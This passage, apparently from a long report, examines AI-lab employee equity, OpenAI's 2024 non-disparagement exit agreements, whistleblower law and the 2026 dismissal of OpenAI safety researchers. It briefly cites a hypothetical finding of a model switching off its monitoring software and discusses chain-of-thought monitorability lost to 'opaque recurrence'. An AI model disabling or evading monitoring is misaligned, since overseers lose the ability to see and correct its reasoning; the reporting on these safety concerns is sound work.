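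Anthropic's lock-up covers former employees as well as current ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first results in early 2027. After that, most employees must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require a wait of at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic has set 60 days for many employees.

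Even a public share price can be a poor guide to what staff will eventually get. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on Friday 20 November. An employee who valued an unvested grant at the opening price would have overstated its worth at that close by about a quarter.

The listing makes leaving more expensive, because anyone with unvested shares now knows there are buyers for them. It may also make leaving easier to afford, because staff who have sold a tenth of a large vested holding can live without a salary for a long time. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper gain of $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, with $50.1 billion from options that had vested and about $48 billion from options that had not. These totals don't show what any one person held,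 least of all a recent hire.

OpenAI staff will probably wait longer for a listing. The company filed confidential papers in June 2026 without naming a date. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that it is preparing to list in 2027.

### Forfeited money as a signal

NDTV gave a popular version of the argument the day after Coxon's interview with Mills. It reported that most people who raise alarms about an employer wait until their money is safe, and that each person who gives up real money to voice a fear makes that fear harder to dismiss.

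NDTV also embellished Mills's account. Mills had written that researchers who resigned earlier over safety, particularly from Google, did so "presumably after their stock vested". NDTV reported that most of them had cashed out first, dropping the "presumably" and treating vesting as a sale. Coxon had told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation. NDTV paraphrased this as not wanting to make the company more valuable, a moral motive he had not mentioned in that remark.

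The argument has a respectable basis in economics. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the American economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify productive workers when they cannot observe productivity directly. He imagined some workers who produce 1 unit and others who produce 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y but costs the second group, who find it easier, only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. If y\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get that much education, so it identifies them even if it teaches them nothing.

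Spence's result depends on the signal being harder to send for one group than for the other. Forfeiting shares costs a sincere critic and an insincere one the same amount, so the difference must come from what each gains by leaving. A sincere critic may gain a clear conscience or some hope of preventing a disaster, while an insincere critic gains only outside rewards, such as attention or a better job. The forfeiture separates the two if the lost shares are worth more than those outside rewards but less than what leaving is worth to the sincere critic.

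So the argument needs three premises: that the loss is real, that an insincere person would be unwilling to bear it, and that sincerity makes the warning more likely to be true.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the argument depends on the third premise. Suppose a listener hears a researcher's warning and thinks the researcher is 60 per cent likely to be sincere. The listener then learns that the researcher left before any shares vested. If 30 per cent of sincere critics would do that and only 5 per cent of insincere ones, the forfeiture is six times as likely from a sincere critic. The odds of sincerity rise from 3:2 to 9:1, a probability of 90 per cent.

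Suppose the listener first thought the warning 20 per cent likely to be true. An insincere warning leaves that probability unchanged. A sincere one is some evidence, but it is a forecast about technology that nobody has built, so assume that researchers would sincerely reach this view only twice as often if it were true as if it were false. A sincere warning then raises the probability to 33 per cent. Weighting the two cases by the chance that the researcher is sincere gives 28 per cent before the listener knows about the money and 32 per cent afterwards. Certainty that the researcher was sincere would add only one more percentage point.

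The result changes if the researcher reports something they saw, such as a test result the company hid. An honest insider is unlikely to be wrong about this, so suppose a sincere report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. With the other numbers unchanged, the forfeiture raises the listener's confidence in the claim from 51 to 66 per cent. Giving up money is mainly evidence of honesty, so it helps most when the listener's main doubt is whether the witness is lying. Coxon's warnings were mostly forecasts, and few people thought he was lying about what he feared.

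### Other explanations for the sacrifice

How hard the loss is to bear depends heavily on the researcher's existing wealth. Someone who sold $11 million of OpenAI shares in 2025 can forgo a million dollars at the next employer far more easily than a colleague with no savings. In Spence's terms, the signal is then easier for the rich to send whether or not they are sincere, so it partly measures wealth. This applies to Coxon to some extent because of his OpenAI equity, but outsiders don't know how large that stake was relative to the grant he gave up.

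That stake could also give him a motive to harm a competitor, but he criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic and wanted the whole industry to slow down, which would presumably lower OpenAI's value too.

The suspicion of hype is harder to dismiss. Investors can also take a warning that superintelligence is only a few years away as a sign that AI developers are building something extraordinarily powerful. Coxon said he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but he could still profit from OpenAI's. His later promise to give away the full value of his OpenAI stake will remove that motive if he keeps it, but until then he has given up little. The same standard should apply to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have each pledged 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy. According to IBTimes UK, the company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. Some OpenAI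 staff have gone further by placing shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that commit the money to good causes.

Fame is another possible reward, and Coxon received plenty of it, but he had little reason to expect it when he posted. He was little known outside the field, and few resignation threads spread so widely. An insincere person in his place would have accepted a sure loss for a small chance of fame, and risked never working at a frontier developer again. Calculated self-promotion is therefore an unlikely explanation in his case. It will be more plausible for people who leave later, since they have seen how much attention he got.

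The second premise has a less obvious gap, which is that researchers forfeit unvested shares by leaving, whether or not they speak. Someone who leaves quietly because of exhaustion or a better offer loses the same amount, and could add a warning without losing more equity. Coxon says he decided to leave before he decided to do it publicly. The forfeiture is therefore good evidence that he wanted to leave Anthropic, and somewhat weaker evidence for everything in the thread. But he did connect the two decisions by giving the same fears as his reason for leaving.

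The largest difficulty is that sincere people are often wrong, and making a sacrifice does not prevent this. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026, makes a similar point about reputation in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, where he says that being famous does not mean someone understands the risks of AI. His example is Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher who in 2015 compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

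People who resign in public are also a self-selected group. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If one in a thousand would come to expect catastrophe whatever the evidence, the company would have about five frightened, sincere critics even if the danger were small. A single resignation is therefore much weaker evidence about the risk than a survey of the staff would be, particularly an anonymous one. The silence of other employees is also weak evidence, since many have a large financial reason to stay and keep their doubts private.

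### Critics who keep their shares

Even if giving up shares makes a critic more credible, keeping them makes a critic only slightly less so. In the calculation above, 70 per cent of sincere critics keep their shares, as do 95 per cent of insincere ones. Learning that a critic kept theirs lowers the chance of sincerity from 60 per cent to about 53, and the chance that the forecast is true from 28 per cent to 27. The effect is small because most critics of both kinds keep vested shares, which are pay for work already done.

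The direction of the bias matters more. A former employee who holds shares in the company they criticise could lose money if investors or regulators take the criticism seriously. Anthropic's lock-up strengthens this effect, because former staff cannot quickly sell most of their shares before speaking. Their holdings give them a reason to understate problems or say nothing, so reporting something damaging goes against their own interest. Readers may still suspect hype in warnings about how powerful AI will become, but that suspicion makes little sense when the allegation is that the company hid an accident or broke a promise.

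The claim that these critics are compromised is most plausible when the company can still affect their holdings, for example by threatening their vested shares. That leverage is a reason to worry about what the critics leave out.

Turner had worked at DeepMind for more than two years, so he had probably earned some Alphabet shares. He resigned over a Pentagon contract that, he says, put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Before resigning, he sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative and gathered more than 250 colleagues behind a petition. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments do not bind the company. Anyone who could read the contract could settle much of this dispute without knowing what happened to his shares.

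## Vested equity and non-disparagement agreements

A researcher who resigns forfeits her unvested shares whether or not she criticises the company, so losing them gives her no reason to keep quiet. A threat to take her vested shares does give her a reason, because the company carries it out only if she speaks or refuses to promise silence. That threat can deter her from speaking for years after she leaves.

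If the invented researcher with the $4.8 million grant leaves at month 30, she forfeits $1.8 million in unvested shares and keeps $3 million. On ordinary terms, she can then criticise the company without losing more equity. If the company can cancel vested shares, criticising it costs her the other $3 million. It would have cost her $700,000 if she had left at month 7, and would cost the full $4.8 million if she left after four years. The loss grows with length of service, so it is largest for the people who have seen the most inside the company.

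Coxon avoided this at Anthropic by leaving before any of his shares vested, as he told Mills. He was more exposed to OpenAI, where he still held equity.

### OpenAI's exit papers

On 17 May 2024 Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that OpenAI was making departing staff choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company. Five days later Vox, the news site she wrote for, published details from hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The process worked like this:

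1. The condition was already in the incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity. A departing employee's vested units, OpenAI's equivalent of shares, would disappear unless the person signed a general release within 60 days.
2. On leaving, the employee received the release. This is ordinarily a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, and employers often pay severance to get one. OpenAI offered only the units the employee had already earned.
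3. The release included a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Anyone who signed promised not to make derogatory statements in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, and accepted liability for all the damage a breach might cause.
4. A confidentiality clause covered the agreement itself, so former employees could not even acknowledge that they had signed one.
5. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to sign, although the equity documents allowed 60. When employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives resisted, and warned one of them that not signing could affect their equity.
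6. One former employee still refused and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

The threat to exclude him from tender offers was almost as serious as cancellation, because he had hardly any other way to sell his equity. OpenAI could make vested equity nearly worthless to its owner and still truthfully say that it had never taken any back. The incorporation documents gave the company complete discretion over who could sell, and allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

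The secrecy clause caused a different harm by making former employees' silence misleading. Someone who says nothing critical for years seems to have no criticisms, and outsiders could not have known that a contract might be the reason for the silence. New recruits also could not learn from former staff what they would have to sign when they left.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the weeks after the story broke, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. The figure is a guess based on an incomplete list of former staff. The threat to equity did not apply to everyone. One person who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a non-profit, replied that they had no equity to lose.

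It is unclear how much criticism the clause prevented. A former employee who had signed it and later worked with METR wrote in the same discussion that the financial penalty had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought three other things held researchers back more: confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can make life harder for a critic or the critic's friends, and the wish to remain a neutral expert. This is one account, from someone who had sold all their equity in 2023. People who still held millions of dollars in units had more reason to be afraid and to keep that fear private.

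### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and left in April 2024 without signing a non-disparagement agreement. He estimated in a LessWrong discussion started by the pseudonymous user simeon_c that the equity he was giving up had made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. TIME later put the equity's value at about $2 million. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

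Kokotajlo could have quit, signed the non-disparagement agreement and kept his vested equity. He risked that equity only to stay free to speak, so his choice is better evidence of a commitment to speaking than the loss of unvested shares would be. Employees lose unvested shares when they quit, whether or not they sign.

Kokotajlo was less free to speak than many readers assumed, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI still applied. He could say that he had lost confidence in the company, which the exit agreement would have prevented, but he could not reveal internal information to explain why. In the same thread, another commenter asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done by donating the money. Someone replied that people who have secretly promised not to criticise a leading AI company should not hold senior posts in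 AI safety or policy, so signing might have kept him from more valuable work.

Piper reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity, while OpenAI insisted that it had never cancelled anyone's. Both could be true, because he had left only weeks earlier. The 60 days had probably not run out, so he may have given up units that the company had not yet formally cancelled. According to a later comment in the LessWrong thread, OpenAI returned them after the press coverage. If so, he accepted the loss of his equity when he refused to sign but later got it back.

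Kokotajlo may not have been the only one to refuse. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who were not bound either, because they had not signed or because OpenAI had never offered them the agreement. Kokotajlo's case became important because he talked about it publicly.

### What OpenAI took back

Sam Altman apologised on X the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, but that its exit papers should never have contained a provision allowing it. He added that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

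Altman signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo took this to suggest that he did know about the terms. His signature proves that he was responsible for them, but it does not settle what he knew, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. In emails that spring, OpenAI's representatives told individual employees that refusing to sign could affect their equity and described this as standard practice, which is harder to explain as an oversight.

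On 23 May, in a memo seen by CNBC, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms (promises not to recruit former colleagues). OpenAI also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering a "majority" of past employees, since OpenAI excluded people whose clause was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to disparage them.

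| Matter | What OpenAI undertook in May 2024 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Vested units | Not to cancel them, whether or not the person signed | Whether it would delete the power to cancel from the incorporation documents |
| Non-disparagement | To drop it from standard papers and release former staff | Mutual clauses and individually negotiated agreements |
| Tender offers | It expected former staff to keep selling at the same price wherever they worked | Whether it could exclude someone for criticism or for not signing |
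| Secrecy about the agreement | Not to enforce the agreement, in some of the emails | Whether people who received other wording could mention it |
| Confidential information | Nothing | The duty to keep it secret stayed in force |

People feared that OpenAI would exclude its critics from tender offers, but in a carefully worded answer, the company addressed employees who had joined competitors instead.

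Former employees reported in the *Canaries* discussion that some of the emails said OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement, while others released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One person who received the narrower wording realised that they could now criticise OpenAI but might still be barred from mentioning that they had ever promised not to. They asked the company for permission to mention it, and got it. The former employee who later worked with METR pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was uncertain. A court might well hold OpenAI to a promise that people had relied on, but a former employee who spoke out would bear the risk that it would not.

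By early June only five people had publicly confirmed their release. That count is a poor guide to how many had received the email, since people unsure whether they could mention the agreement had good reason to stay quiet. On 1 August 2024 Altman used stronger language, writing on X that in May OpenAI had "voided" the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

### A Right to Warn

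On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

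The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to tell anyone. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them from doing it. They asked companies to commit to four principles, which in shortened form are:

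1. No agreements that prohibit criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation for such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit".
2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
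4. No retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle covers the gap in OpenAI's May promises, because excluding a critic from a tender offer hinders a vested benefit without cancelling it.

The fourth principle would require much more of companies than the others. A company can give up non-disparagement clauses without losing any secrets, but under this principle it would have to tolerate some breaches of confidence. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, answers part of this worry by separating trade secrets, which would let another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions about safety. The signatories also accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But someone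 has to decide whether a process has failed. Leaving that decision to the employee alone would give the company very little protection against an honest mistake, while leaving it to the company would make the principle almost worthless. An independent organisation, like the one the second principle calls for, seems the best candidate.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. In a newspaper interview, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer noted that the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories were forbidden to reveal something serious or had nothing serious to reveal.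 The letter is most persuasive as an argument about contracts, because OpenAI's were public by then.

### The complaint to the SEC

A few weeks later, one or more anonymous whistleblowers took the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can impose penalties. Their letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, is dated 1 July 2024 and refers to a formal complaint they had already filed. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* brought the letter to public attention in mid-July. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the whistleblowers wanted the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage staff or investors from contacting regulators.

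They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI made staff waive the rewards the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

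The allegations in the complaint are narrower than the story in Vox. A clause can let a person speak freely to a regulator and still forbid any public criticism, so OpenAI could have fixed everything in the complaint without letting former staff criticize the company on X.

Senator Charles Grassley, a long-standing advocate for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for copies of the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations since 2023, and records of every request by an employee to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it (Grassley, 2024). Those records would be direct evidence on the allegation that employees needed OpenAI's consent to make such disclosures. Whistleblower Network News reported that other senators had asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms it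 could use to punish staff who raise concerns. The SEC does not seem to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements, though it can investigate and close a case without telling the public.

### What the law allows

The complaint relies on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on an agreement's wording alone. In 2015 the engineering company KBR agreed to pay $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although the agency knew of no one who had stayed silent because of it. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower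 awards.

The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities. A researcher can use it to report a belief that OpenAI misled investors about a safety test, but probably not a belief that a lawful product is too dangerous to release, unless the company told investors otherwise.

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the Silenced No More Act has since 2022 restricted clauses that stop workers from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. A separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause must state that the worker may still disclose conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also tell the worker that they can consult a lawyer, and give them a reasonable time to do so, at least five business days. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually include five business days, so it may have met the minimum, but the company's resistance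 to requests for more time makes it harder to call the period reasonable. For workers aged 40 or over, federal law requires at least 21 days if the release covers age discrimination claims.

The act exempts negotiated settlements of claims the worker has already brought. It also protects only statements about unlawful conduct, which leaves out most of what AI researchers have warned about. In 2024 no law required a company to be cautious about superintelligence. Later statutes protect some reports of catastrophic risk, but they do not give former staff a general right to criticise.

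The US National Labor Relations Act protects the right of most private-sector employees to act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board decided that an employer breaks this law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The case concerned a Michigan hospital that had offered severance to eleven workers it was dismissing. The act excludes supervisors, so the decision would not help a team leader, and a warning about human extinction may not count as speech about working conditions. The board's position also tends to change with the party in power, and in February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on how to apply the case.

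OpenAI's scheme may have been most vulnerable under ordinary contract law. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. The company could have argued that the units had always been conditional on signing a release. But an employee who agrees to sign a "release" expects to give up the right to sue, and might persuade a court that this did not mean agreeing to lifelong silence. The former employee who later worked with METR had received legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

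Few people wanted to test whether the clauses were enforceable. Even an unenforceable clause can keep someone silent if challenging it means paying lawyers and facing unlimited damages if the lawyers are wrong. The threat to exclude critics from tender offers would have been especially hard to fight, because a company can leave a critic off the list of sellers without suing anybody.

### Anthropic's statement and later policies

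In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on LessWrong to claims that the company had used similar agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing these terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

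This practice was milder than OpenAI's, because employees can decline severance without losing pay they have already earned. McCandlish conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. His promise not to enforce them covered safety concerns, so it is less clear whether it protected a former employee who wanted to criticise, say, the company's military contracts.

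Anthropic made the commitment more formal in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The policy requires any non-disparagement clause the company offers to leave people free to raise safety concerns publicly and to disclose that the clause exists. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other company in its index had released its whistleblowing policy in full. Such policies are useful, but a company can amend them on its own, while changing a signed contract requires the other side's agreement.

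Non-disparagement clauses still have force. In 2025, Meta, which also develops large AI models, invoked one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had signed it as part of a 2017 severance agreement. After she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, Meta went to arbitration, and in March an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order did not stop her publisher from selling it, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee in April. Her clause came with severance, so it lacked the main defect of OpenAI's, which was a condition of keeping shares already earned.

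Outsiders still know little about the contracts that researchers sign in 2026. Developers generally do not publish their exit papers, and listed companies must file their equity plans but not every separation agreement. It is unclear how many former OpenAI employees remain under mutual clauses, or whether OpenAI still has full discretion over who may sell in a tender offer. Coxon's conduct is slight evidence that the old threat has gone. While he held OpenAI equity, he accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and months later he still spoke of the stake as his to give away. He has not reported any pressure over it, but a company would be least likely to punish a critic who is so visible.

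A stock-market listing would weaken the company's hold over former staff more reliably than a promise, because excluding them from a tender offer no longer prevents them from selling once they can use a public market. Anthropic's shareholders became able to sell this way in November 2026, subject to the lock-up, but OpenAI's cannot yet do so.

### The case for non-disparagement clauses

These clauses have legitimate uses, most clearly in settlements. Suppose an employee says that her manager treated her unfairly, and the company denies it. Neither wants a trial, so the company pays her a year's salary and each side promises not to attack the other. The agreement gives her some protection against a damaging reference and lets the company avoid a public quarrel that it might lose even if it did nothing wrong. If the law banned the clause, the company would have less reason to settle, and she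 would probably get less.

Companies also reasonably fear false or misleading attacks. Defamation law covers false statements of fact, but cases are slow and expensive, and a critic can mislead people without saying anything provably false. People tend to believe a former insider, and a company may be unable to correct the story without revealing confidential information about its models or other employees.

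None of this does much to justify OpenAI's standard papers, because they did not settle a dispute. Under them, the company paid nothing new, gave people a week to decide, and promised nothing about its own speech. Defamation law already offers a remedy for false statements, so a non-disparagement clause adds the most protection against true criticism and honest opinion, which outsiders most need to hear.

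A non-disparagement agreement can be fair to both parties and still harm other people. If a researcher accepts a million dollars not to discuss a dangerous product, the public bears the risk but has no say in the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raises a version of this worry about former OpenAI staff who went on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. One commenter replied that people in such jobs already avoid attacking particular companies so that they look neutral, so the clause might change little. But officials who are discreet by choice can still speak up in an emergency. A secret agreement gives them a personal reason not to, and the people relying on their judgement would not know about it.

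A defensible non-disparagement clause would therefore differ considerably from OpenAI's. The company would offer the employee something they did not already own in exchange for signing, allow enough time for legal advice, and let both sides disclose that the clause exists. The clause would also exempt concerns about serious risks to the public. An employer could still use such a clause to settle a personal dispute.

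## Confidential information and dismissals for sharing it

A former employee who is free to criticise a company may still be unable to support the criticism, because the evidence is usually confidential. Daniel Kokotajlo was in this position after he left OpenAI. Current employees also risk dismissal if they share such evidence. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026, saying they had shared confidential information. The researchers deny this, and two of them have said they believe the company dismissed them for pressing it on safety.

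### Four kinds of information

William Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information puts very different things in the second group. It helps to separate four things that an insider might pass on:

1. An opinion about risk, such as "our next model will be too dangerous to release". Stating it need not reveal anything confidential, but outsiders cannot check it.
2. A fact about conduct, such as "managers released the model before the safety team had finished its tests". This is usually confidential, but it would not help a competitor build anything, and a board or regulator badly needs to know it.
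3. A safety finding, such as "the model switched off its monitoring software in three of 200 test runs". A researcher can often report this without explaining how the model works.
4. A trade secret, such as the model's design or training method, which a competitor or a foreign government could copy.

The last two overlap when a model's design causes the safety problem. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a "chain of thought", which people and software can read for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers call how well this works *monitorability*. A finding that a new model's chain of thought reveals less than the old one's is about safety, but explaining why may mean describing the model's design. The October dispute is largely about this overlap.

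### Confidentiality agreements and trade secret immunity

Researchers who join a frontier developer normally sign a confidentiality agreement. It usually covers all non-public information they learn through their work, including safety findings and facts about conduct as well as trade secrets, and it continues to apply after they leave. If an employee breaks the agreement, the company can dismiss them, sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure.

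Trade secret law protects less information, but its penalties are heavier and can include prison. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A model's architecture clearly qualifies. A record of a skipped safety test usually would not, though a company might argue that its test results are valuable to competitors.

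The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives narrow immunity to people who reveal a trade secret (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). It covers a disclosure made in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or similar proceeding. A worker who sues over retaliation for reporting a violation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case if any document containing it stays under seal.

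Suppose a researcher believes her employer lied to a regulator about a model whose design makes it hard to monitor. She can send the design in confidence to California's attorney general or her own lawyer, but not to a reporter or to METR, which is neither a public official nor a law firm. If she thinks the design is dangerous but lawful, she has no immunity, because immunity requires her to suspect a violation of law.

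The immunity covers only liability under trade secret law. It does not stop the company from dismissing her, and the company may still be able to sue her for breach of contract. It also does not excuse breaking into files to get the information. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts let an insurer's case go ahead against an employee who had given its documents to his lawyer, because the court could not yet tell whether he had taken them solely to report wrongdoing. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

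Company rules can offer more protection than this. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, forbids retaliation against staff who report concerns in good faith to an outside authority, which they may do without telling the company first. But the outside authorities it describes are government bodies such as regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress, so this protection does not cover a report to METR. The policy also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

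### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 position paper arguing that developers should preserve monitorability, the ability to see into a model's reasoning. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak, Balesni and Wang later worked on safety at OpenAI, and their open letter of 8 October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes what each of them did there. Korbak studied why monitorability had dropped in models like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also took part in that investigation and worked with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She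 had also coined the term "pacing" for a managed slowdown, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that popularised it.

The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of the inquiry, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason at length without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel of about two dozen people, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt.

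Greenblatt was also a contractor for METR, hired to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Staff at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

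On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* identifies the technique as "opaque recurrence". Roughly, a model using it feeds its internal calculations back into itself instead of writing them out as text. Pachocki called the article "confused", but he too was worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

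Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. About a week later the company summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Korbak wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026) that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

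### What each side says

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He later described the charge as a breach of trust through "unsanctioned channels". In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

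OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked nearly a year earlier to have it removed, but the IT department never acted. According to Korbak and colleagues, her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one in September, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

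OpenAI has said little about what the three researchers did. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) reproduces the company's first statement, which accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company later said it had not approved their use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It told *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the inquiry had found a significant breach of trust that went further than anything in the researchers' letter, and insisted that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with the decision.

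| Matter | Common ground | Claims by one side | Not shown in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak worked with METR for OpenAI; some of the contact with Greenblatt took place on Signal | The three say they stayed within their jobs; OpenAI says they broke clear policies | Any message that contained confidential information |
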